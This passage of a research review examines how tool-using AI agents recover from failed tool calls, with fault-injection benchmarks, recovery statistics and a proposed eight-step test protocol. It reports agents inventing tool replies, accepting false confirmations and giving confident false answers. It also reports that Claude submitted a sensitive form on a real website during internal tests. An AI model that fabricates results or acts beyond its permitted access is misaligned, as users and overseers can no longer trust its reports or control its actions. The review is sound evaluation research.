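Polyakov and colleagues reviewed the error cases by hand, and their table lists at most 15 across the 114 real tasks. Ten involved an ordinary HTTP error message, two were internal errors in the API, and in three the model had produced nonsense. The labels are ambiguous, but they seem to mean that the agent recovered from six of the HTTP errors and both internal errors. If so, recovery explains at most eight of the 12 extra successes. The others would have to come from better first calls or from chance.

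Two internal errors are far too few to show how the agent handles outages, but one printed example involves a fault the agent didn't cause. A user wanted a Chuck Norris joke about music, and the dataset's answer was to request a random joke from the "music" category. When the live service returned a 404 to that call, the trained model switched to the service's search function and found a joke. A simulator that followed the documentation would probably have accepted the first call, so this is a small case of recovery from a failure that nobody designed.

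A second test gives clearer evidence of recovery. It has 89 requests for five real tools, covering unit conversion, time conversion, locations, nutrition and flight schedules. The agent gets three attempts at each request, so its score after the first attempt can be compared with its score after the last. In the harder version, the documentation contains no examples of how to call the tools:

| Training | Correct on first attempt | Correct on last attempt |
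|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Corrections in a separate round | 33.6% | 57.3% |
| Corrections mixed in from the start | 44.9% | 62.9% |

Extra attempts added 18 to 24 points when the agent had been trained on corrections, and nothing when it had not. For tools that existed only as descriptions, the training errors came from stand-in functions that only checked the arguments. Practice on very crude simulated errors therefore helped the agent with real error messages.

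The agent again caused the errors itself. For example, the unit converter accepts "Pa" but not "Pascals", and the agent had to work this out from the error message. It corrected 93% of badly formatted calls but only 46% of calls with a wrong value, for which the error message often didn't help. When the documentation did include examples, the agent scored 72.9% on both the first and the last attempt, with or without training on corrections.

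The abstract makes ToolReflection look stronger than this. It reports gains of 25.4% on the easier version and 56.2% on the harder one, but the baseline for both is a model trained on only 23 tools, mostly for images. Adding made-up tools to the training data, without any corrections, produced all of the first gain and 33.7 points of the second. Corrections produced the remaining 22.5 points.

In a third test, on 100 multi-step tasks with services from ToolBench, the success rate rose from 13% to 17%. The training errors came from real services, so this result doesn't test whether simulated practice carries over. The agent's ability to recover was limited. It corrected its errors in 7 tasks and failed to in 28, and in most of those 28 it made up the tool's reply itself.

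### What the Amap rerun tests

Lv and colleagues tested whether the weaknesses they had found came from their sandbox. They replaced one of its 12 tools, a distance calculator, with the driving-distance API of Amap, a Chinese mapping service. They put real Amap responses into the training and test data and retrained the SFT and RL models.

The same patterns appeared with real services. The SFT model still carried on with its plan after receiving a message with instructions to use another tool, while the RL model adapted. Both lost accuracy when a tool returned nothing, and both rarely refused when a task had become impossible. The results appear only as charts, so it is hard to judge how much they differ from the sandbox results.

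This is good evidence that the diagnosis doesn't depend on artificial distances or tidy response formats. But the models had trained on Amap's responses before the test, so it doesn't show that simulated practice transfers to live failures. The researchers also still injected the failures themselves, so the agents didn't face Amap's own outages or limits. And Lv and colleagues report no rerun of the model that had practised recovery, the one they had repaired with altered transcripts. Moving that model from the sandbox to Amap without retraining would have tested transfer much more directly.

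### General skill with tools carries over a little

*Agent World Model* describes 1,000 artificial environments, each with a database and working code that a language model wrote. The researchers trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning in 526 of them and tested the models on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real MCP servers for maps, financial data, browsing and search. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same tasks with GPT-5 imitating the tools:

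| Model | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5 as the tools | Trained in coded environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.4% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, so the 8-billion-parameter model solved about eight more than before. Even after training, every model failed almost nine tenths of the tasks. Training in the coded environments worked better than training in GPT-5's simulation at all three model sizes, though only by a few tasks each. Li and colleagues found the reverse with office tasks. One possible reason the coded environments did better here is that code keeps track of what has changed, whereas a language model's simulation may omit an earlier booking.

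*Rufus-Air* uses the same collection of environments for one stage of its training and concludes from tests on real servers that such environments provide "a useful general prior for tool orchestration". That's plausible, but both projects measured overall success, so an agent could improve by choosing better tools and still handle a 429 error badly. *Agent World Model*'s training also included no tasks that called for a refusal, and its reward for correct formatting discouraged refusals.

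*MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trains research agents on live responses from servers that search the web and read pages. These agents would encounter any failures those services produce, but the project doesn't study recovery.

### Frontier models on real servers

The companies that make the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a given failure is new to a model. Results for these models therefore can't go in either row of the table above, but they can still show how much trouble real tool errors cause.

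In *MCP-Atlas*, the most extensive test, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. The servers returned genuine rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched data formats. An automated system assigned one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures, and in 10.3% of them that cause was poor recovery from an error.

That is a share of failures, not a recovery rate. Multiplying it by how often a model failed gives the share of all tasks lost this way:

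| Model | Tasks failed | Failures blamed on poor recovery | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 17.8% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.8% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.9% | 18.8% | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| **All 20 models** | **34.6%** | **10.3%** | **3.6%** |

For the best models here, poor recovery caused failure in only one to three tasks in a hundred. But Bandi and colleagues don't report how many runs met an error. If 10% did, the 3.6% of all runs that failed through poor recovery would be about 36% of the runs that met an error, compared with about 7% if half did. The 3.6% is also uncertain because each failure has a single label. An agent that gave up after an error could be counted as stopping too early, which was the most common cause of failure overall at 18.7%.

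The test conditions were also easier than ordinary use. Experts had completed every task beforehand, and the researchers fixed the version of each server and restarted it between runs. An agent would therefore have been less likely to fail because, for example, a supplier had renamed a field.

*The Tool Decathlon*, from October 2025, covers 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. Most models did worse in runs with tool errors, GPT-5 most of all. This may be because errors are more common in harder tasks, rather than because the errors themselves lower success. That explanation would fit the lack of any clear link between a model's error rate and its overall success.

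That benchmark also made recovery easier than it often is. The researchers improved the error handling of many servers, ran some applications on their own machines, and gave agents a tool for waiting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, completed 38.6% of the tasks, and current models are much better.

### Real error messages can mislead strong models

Real tools return error messages that few catalogues would list. In *MCPToolBench++* (2025), for example, a server couldn't find a browser program at the expected path, and a search service returned status code 432, which isn't a standard HTTP code.

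In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. About a third included instructions on what to do next. Of the 67 instructions for credential problems, 62 involved a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. An agent that can only call the server's tools can't follow these 62, although a developer can.

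They then put this real wording into BFCL's simulated tools and tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. The agents had no terminal or clock. The table gives average recovery for two of the seven types of failure:

| What the failed call returned | Expired credentials | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and advice meant for developers | 45% | 6% |
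| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For expired credentials, the advice was to run a terminal command. The agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the conversation, yet many stopped when they read the command. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, did worst, recovering in 75% of cases when it read only the cause and in 6% when it also read the command.

The rate-limit figures are harder to interpret. The advice was "Wait before retrying", and an agent without a clock may be right to stop. The simulated service accepted a second call immediately, so the test rewarded agents that ignored the limit, whereas a real service might have refused them again.

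A capable model should understand a rate limit however a server phrases it, but these results show that a single added sentence can still change what the agent does. Wording is therefore a more serious weakness of PALADIN's training data than it had seemed. Wording mattered much less when the agent had made the mistake itself. For wrong units, missing arguments, wrong tools and nonexistent resources, every message gave a recovery rate within four points of the rate for "Operation failed." Most of the live errors in ToolReflection were the agent's own mistakes, so ToolReflection's success may not extend to expired logins and rate limits.

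The effect of an error message can also depend on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They left the error in the tool's result, repeated it in a new user message, or replaced the failed call with a note. When they replaced the call, Llama models often kept going after errors that should have made them stop. Keeping the call and repeating the error in a new user message avoided this, although no arrangement was best for every model.

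The new message raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Some of this gain may come from a sentence of advice in the message, for example that a retry should work. Woo and colleagues found no measurable gain on tasks from the other benchmark they used, which Kraishan built.

Agent frameworks differ in how they present errors. Google's has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, while others let developers write their own handling. An agent that learned to recover in one framework may therefore react differently to the same 429 error in another, even if the simulator copied the airline's message exactly.

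## How should robustness to unfamiliar failures be tested?

A convincing test would break real software in ways the agent never practised on, check what the agent did to that software, and estimate how many live failures the test still misses. No published test seems to do all of this, but most of the parts exist. Combining them takes care, because people often conclude more from a fault-injection score than it supports.

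### What a fault-injection score can support

Suppose `book_flight` returns "confirmed" although the airline has no reservation, and the agent tells the user that the flight is booked. If the agent never looked up the reservation, it had no evidence that the booking had failed, so we can't conclude that it ignored evidence.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark around this distinction. They used the simulated shop and airline from τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, and planted one false fact in each run:

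| Fault | What the agent reads | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | A return flight dated too early | The outbound flight in the same record |
| Payment source | The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same record |
| Item option | The wrong version of an ordered product | The product's own record, once the agent can match it to the order |
| Failed write | "Success" after an update that never happened | Looking up the reservation again |

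Five models made 1,191 runs with these faults. A model got the faulty version of a task only if it had already solved the clean version.

He and colleagues count an agent as having accepted a false fact despite timely evidence only if the step at which the contrary evidence became visible to it, $T_E$, came before the step at which it first used the affected fact, $T_S$.

The failed writes show how much this rule matters. In the main analysis, agents accepted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those 101 they never saw the evidence against it, and in another 27 they saw it only after they had used the false fact. Only the remaining 17 runs support the claim that agents accepted the confirmation despite the evidence. Going by the published percentages, the evidence arrived in time in about 40% of all 141 runs, and agents overlooked it in roughly 30% of those.

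An agent that often falls for a fault may therefore be failing to check, rather than misjudging what it finds. Models differed widely in how often they saw the evidence in time, from all 29 runs for GPT-5.6 Luna to none of 30 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The interface also affected the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, four models accepted the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76.

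Agents can also miss an error when they have the evidence to detect it. In all 149 runs with a wrong return date, the agents accepted the date even though the outbound flight in the same record made it impossible.

"Recovery" can also mean several things. An agent may avoid the error, correct its belief afterwards, or undo the damage. The agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which evidence about a failed write came too late, but still endorsed it at the end of 14 of the 17 in which the evidence came in time. A test that scored only the last message would rate the late group far better, although both groups had made the same mistake. Such a test could also credit an agent for admitting that a flight isn't booked, even if the agent never goes on to book it.

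### A protocol in eight steps

A test of recovery from unfamiliar failures could go as follows:

1. Hold out whole families of faults from training, not just new wordings.
2. Vary new tools and new faults separately.
3. Replay failures recorded from live services.
4. Inject faults into real software through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool.
5. Run the same tasks without faults.
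6. Score the final state by fixed rules.
7. Use different models to write the training data, simulate any tools and grade the runs.
8. Report detection, recovery, correct stopping and harm separately.

### Keeping the test faults unfamiliar

Zhou and colleagues held out a whole family of faults by training on altered requests and tool lists and testing on runtime errors. Practice seems to carry over mainly between faults that call for the same response, so a family should probably contain every fault with the same remedy. For example, to test whether an agent can work out when to wait, the tester has to remove both rate limits and overloaded servers from its training, then repeat the test with another family. The tester should also switch off any look-up like PALADIN's for part of the test.

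Crossing new tools with new faults gives four scores instead of one. With invented recovery rates:

| | Familiar fault | New fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar tool** | 90% | 75% |
| **New tool** | 86% | 55% |

Here performance drops 4 points with a new tool, 15 with a new fault, and 35 with both, nearly twice the sum of the separate drops. A single score for "unseen" failures would hide this and could cause the same confusion as PALADIN's 95.2%.

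### Replaying failures that really happened

A recorded failure has the wording and timing of a live one, and every agent can face the same one. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of each model or tool call an agent makes. It is designed for testing changes to the code around an agent, and lets a developer play back part of a run and execute the rest live. In a trial on six small incidents, Chawla and Koul made 192 deliberate changes to the safeguard code. Tests that ran the tool live caught 51 of these, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. Tests that played everything back caught none, because the changed code never ran.

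Replaying a whole transcript to test a new agent would only show what the old agent did. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measures this problem in runs where a different model takes over partway. When the switch came early, 92% to 97% of the later decisions in a replay were scored against situations that never arose for the new model. The recording is therefore useful up to the failure, but after that the agent needs a working service to act on.

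Restoring that service to the right condition is difficult. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark with its own set of simulated apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals on every check. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the extra mismatches were trivial differences in login tokens, and when Liu and Lu compared only databases and test results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4. But even a matching run could hide a difference. In one pair, the same password-reset request got the same reply but left different database entries, because the random-number generators were in different states.

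A tester can control such things in a private copy of the software, but not in an airline's booking system. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce recorded exceptions, which software often uses to report failed calls, so it would need extending before it could replay many of the failures relevant here.

### Breaking real software, with controls

A proxy lets a tester make a tool fail without changing the tool or the agent, as Iannillo and colleagues did with MCP servers. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026; not the Gupta who wrote ReliabilityBench) took a similar approach with his own isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code. The agents had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. Software between the agents and GitLab could impose a rate limit of one or five seconds, reject the first three attempts to change anything, revoke a permission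 partway through, or fake a successful verification. It also kept its own record of whether each action had happened.

The study mainly tested whether advice on recovery helps. An agent that gets advice also gets an extra turn, which might help by itself, so the comparison group got a neutral reminder to take one more turn. With GPT-4o mini, an old model, the advice lowered success by 8.3 percentage points compared with the reminder. In all 20 cases where only the neutral group succeeded, the tool had returned a rate limit. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", and the agents that received it reported the task incomplete and stopped, although the limit lasted no more than five seconds. Revised advice, which came with extra information about what had already happened, later improved the same model's results.

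Runs without faults are just as important. With the neutral reminder, GPT-4.1 met all the task requirements in only 17 of 32 fault-free runs. It created the right files and issues in all 32, but skipped required reading and verification in the other 15. A tester who looked only at runs with faults would have blamed the faults for similar omissions.

In some runs, the agent never encounters the planned fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, this happened in 118 of 2,100 runs because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was supposed to truncate a result, there was nothing to truncate. Iannillo and colleagues had 55 such runs out of 450, and excluding them raises the average loss in task completion from 60% to 67%. It makes sense to publish both figures, since agents that avoid a broken tool may be showing good judgement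 or answering from memory.

### Scoring what the agent did

A rule can check a booking directly. In ReliabilityBench, for example, the rule checks for a reservation with the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name. When the task is only to quote a fare, a rule can compare the quote with the known correct fare.

Models judge an agent's behaviour much less reliably than its final answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two models sorted 216 runs by type of behaviour, such as looping or drifting off the task, and agreed on only 67%. They agreed on 94% when they compared the final answers with the known truth. He et al. found that automated judges were particularly bad at identifying when something happened in a run. The most accurate judge located the first use of the false fact in 51% of runs, whereas three human reviewers agreed on the exact step in 84 of 86 runs.

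Rule-based checkers can have bugs too. Sachin Gupta wrote a second checker that shared no code with the original, and the two agreed on all 1,879 known outcomes in the main study. Both checkers read the same saved data, though, so neither could catch a mistake in how the test collected it.

It is hard to keep the models being tested separate from the models that simulate or grade the test, and PALADIN's tests didn't. The judge in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Claude Opus 5.5, wasn't one of the four agents, but another Claude model was. In SSCBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro plays the customer and is also one of the five agents. Fixed rules reduce the effect of this overlap because they leave less for a model to decide.

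The four scores need different denominators:

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Detection | Faulty results that the agent treats as suspect, and correct results that it wrongly suspects |
| Recovery | Failures with a way round them after which the task ends in the right state |
| Correct stopping | Impossible tasks that end with an accurate report, and possible tasks that the agent abandons |
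| Harm | Runs with a duplicate action, a forbidden action or an invented result, whether or not the task succeeded |

A single score can make two very different agents look alike. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, DeepSeek-V4 reached the right answer in 67.6% of runs with faults and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. But Haiku confidently gave a false answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek. Someone who has to act on the answers would care more about the difference in confident false answers.

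### How much of this do existing tests do?

ReliabilityBench, which Aayush Gupta published in January 2026, already compares runs with and without faults and uses rules to score the final state. It also repeats each task and rewords the request, because an agent that copes with a fault once may not do so again. Its 1,280 runs cover 20 tasks in four simulated settings and use two models that are now old. An agent that alternated reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%).

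The difference of nearly 14 points has a margin of error of about 17, so it could be due to chance. The ranking of faults is even less certain. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but agents passed only four fewer runs with rate limits than with timeouts (75 of 80 versus 79 of 80). The 1,280 runs are divided among models, agent designs, wordings and faults, so each comparison rests on far fewer runs than the total.

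The table compares six tests on five of the steps:

| | Fault family held out of training | Real software | Fault-free runs | Final state scored by rule | Honest stopping scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aayush Gupta | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sachin Gupta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | No | Yes | Yes | No, a model compares answers with the truth | Yes |
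| Iannillo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No, a model grades the run | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No, a rule checks the next call | No |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No, the score is whether the agent accepted the fault | No |

Only Zhou and colleagues trained an agent, so the first column is mostly empty. None of the six studies replays recorded live failures or combines new tools with new faults. Other tests produce failures differently. Woo and colleagues note that Gaia2, a benchmark of general assistants, gives each tool a random chance of failing, while MCP-Atlas relies on whatever real servers return.

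### Allowing for failures that nobody tested

However good the test, some live failures will be of kinds it doesn't contain, so the forecast is again a range, as it was for the mined mix. If 80% of field failures resemble the catalogue and the agent recovers from 90% of those, its overall recovery rate lies between $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ and $72\% + 20\% = 92\%$. In general, with an unseen share $u$ and a recovery rate $r$ on the rest,

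$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u.$$

The range would be wider in practice because $r$ is an estimate. If the 90% came from 90 recoveries in 100 failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 82.6% and 94.5%, and the range for all failures would widen to between 66% and 96%.

Under this formula, guaranteeing a recovery rate of 85% when $r$ is 90% requires a catalogue complete enough to keep the unseen share at or below 5.6%. Results on held-out families could justify a lower limit above zero for recovery from unseen failures, but only if the tester assumes that failures nobody thought of are no harder than those deliberately held out, which seems optimistic.

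### Estimating the unseen share

If the catalogue comes from forums or documentation, the tester can easily estimate the share of live failures missing from it by taking a random sample of live failures and counting how many match no entry. This stops working once the tester adds those failures to the catalogue, because then every recorded failure matches. The tester then has to estimate how likely the next live failure is to be of a kind not yet recorded.

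The Good-Turing rule answers it. The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited it to Turing. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $s$, by the total number of failures recorded, $n$:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{s}{n}$$

Suppose an agent has met 200 live failures, and 12 of them were each the only one of their kind, such as an HTML maintenance page or a price in the wrong currency. The estimated share of new failures that will be of an unrecorded kind is then $12/200 = 6\%$. If the agent recovers from 90% of failures of recorded kinds, its overall recovery rate should lie between 84.6% and 90.6%, depending on how many of the unrecorded kinds it can handle.

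Of the 200 recorded failures, 12 are unlike any of the others. Each of these 12 would have been a new kind of failure if it had come last, so the rule uses their share of the record, 12 in 200, to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the rule into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many random inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the rule can put an upper limit on the chance of an error even when a fuzzing campaign has found none. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply it to the defects that users will meet in newly released software, which is closer to an agent's situation than fuzzing is.

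They describe $s/n$ as an upper bound, but it is one only on average. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of failures, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{s}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n} = \mathbb{E}[u].$$

The two sides are nearly equal, so the estimate from any one sample can easily be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached the true value only 53% of the time, so a cautious tester would add a margin to it.

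The rule also depends on assumptions that tool failures can violate:

- **The failures are separate draws from a stable mix.** One outage that causes 100 failed calls adds 100 to $n$ but tells the tester about one event. Counting outages instead of calls would help. If suppliers keep changing their tools, old records also say little about next month.
- **The record contains encounters and not reports.** The GitHub threads that Iannillo and colleagues mined are unsuitable, because they usually record each defect only once, which makes nearly every kind look rare.
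- **Someone noticed the failure.** Silent failures that nobody caught aren't in the record, and the estimate doesn't cover them.
- **The kinds are sensibly defined.** If a 429 from each airline counts as its own kind, there will be more one-off kinds and a higher estimate.

Applying the rule to simulated faults would only measure how much more variety the simulator can produce, which need not match how live services behave.

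### How many live failures are enough?

Suppose an agent recovers from 90% of simulated failures and a tester wants to know whether the live rate is ten points lower. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. When the two sets of failures are separate, each needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

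failures, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recovery rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With rates of 90% and 80%, this comes to about 200 of each. Other designs need more or fewer:

| Comparison | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 90% against 80%, separate failures | 200 in each group |
| 60% against 50%, separate failures | 390 in each group |
| 80% live against a 90% rate already known almost exactly | 100 live |
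| Same failures in both conditions, 10% get worse and none get better | 78 pairs |
| Same failures in both conditions, 15% get worse and 5% get better | 155 pairs |

The figure of 78 comes from *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which also gives 157 pairs for a change of five points. The other figures are approximate calculations. Since simulated failures are easy to produce, the third row is a realistic plan for a live test.

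A paired comparison, which uses the same cases in both conditions, removes the noise caused by some cases being harder than others. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 programming tasks, a paired comparison could typically detect a difference of 9.2 points, while an unpaired one needed a difference of 18.3. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on real data, paired tests designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference achieved between 79.6% and 82.7%. However, pairing requires repeating the same failure, which is possible with injected and recorded failures but not with an outage that has already ended.

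Failures that share a cause also provide less information than independent ones. If each outage causes five failures whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ times as many failures, or 600 instead of 200. *OpenGameEval* found almost no correlation between outcomes on tasks that shared a game scene, but five failures from one outage are probably much more alike.

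*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before deciding whether a test is worth running. Live tools often fail so rarely that a test would require a very large number of calls. If 99% of calls succeed, as Cursor reports for its own tools, an agent needs about 20,000 calls to encounter 200 failures. At a 99.9% success rate, it needs about 200,000.

### Cost, safety and repeatability on live services

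Running the model can be inexpensive. ReliabilityBench's 480 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 12 cents, and the same number with GPT-4o cost $9.77, although the benchmark's tasks were far shorter than those newer agents do. Time is a bigger constraint. The 1,350 runs by Iannillo and colleagues took about 58 hours on their own hardware, and grading took another 18 hours.

Waiting for failures to occur naturally is least efficient for rare kinds. A kind that makes up 1% of live failures would take about 20,000 failures to appear 200 times. It makes sense for researchers to collect natural failures from agents already in use to learn what goes wrong and how often, and to inject the rare kinds into private copies of real software to measure how well the agent recovers from each.

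Testers should not provoke failures in a service that belongs to someone else. Flooding an airline's site with searches until it returns a 429 error, for example, could slow the site for customers. Sachin Gupta injected faults only into a GitLab installation he controlled, and Aayush Gupta advises against using fault-injection tools to probe production systems without permission.

Even a test that injects no faults can do harm if the agent can act. Anthropic found that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Tests on live services should therefore mostly only read data, and bookings and payments should be made only with test accounts or on a private copy.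 Recordings also need protection because they can contain passwords and personal data, which Chronicle removes before it stores anything.

No one can repeat a live test exactly. Iannillo and colleagues fixed the random seed for their injector so that the same sequence of calls would get the same faults, but the model's behavior still varied from run to run. Publishing the full record of calls and responses would at least let others check the scores. Sachin Gupta has not released his code or complete records, which makes his results harder to verify.

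He does set a good example in handling unfinished runs. In his comparison of advice and neutral reminders for GPT-4.1, 28 of 216 pairs lacked a known result. The advice appeared to help by 1.1 points, but the true difference in the sample could be anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points, depending on how the missing runs would have ended. Accounting for unfinished runs matters more on live services, because the runs that break off are likely to be those with the worst failures, and leaving them out would overstate the agent's performance.
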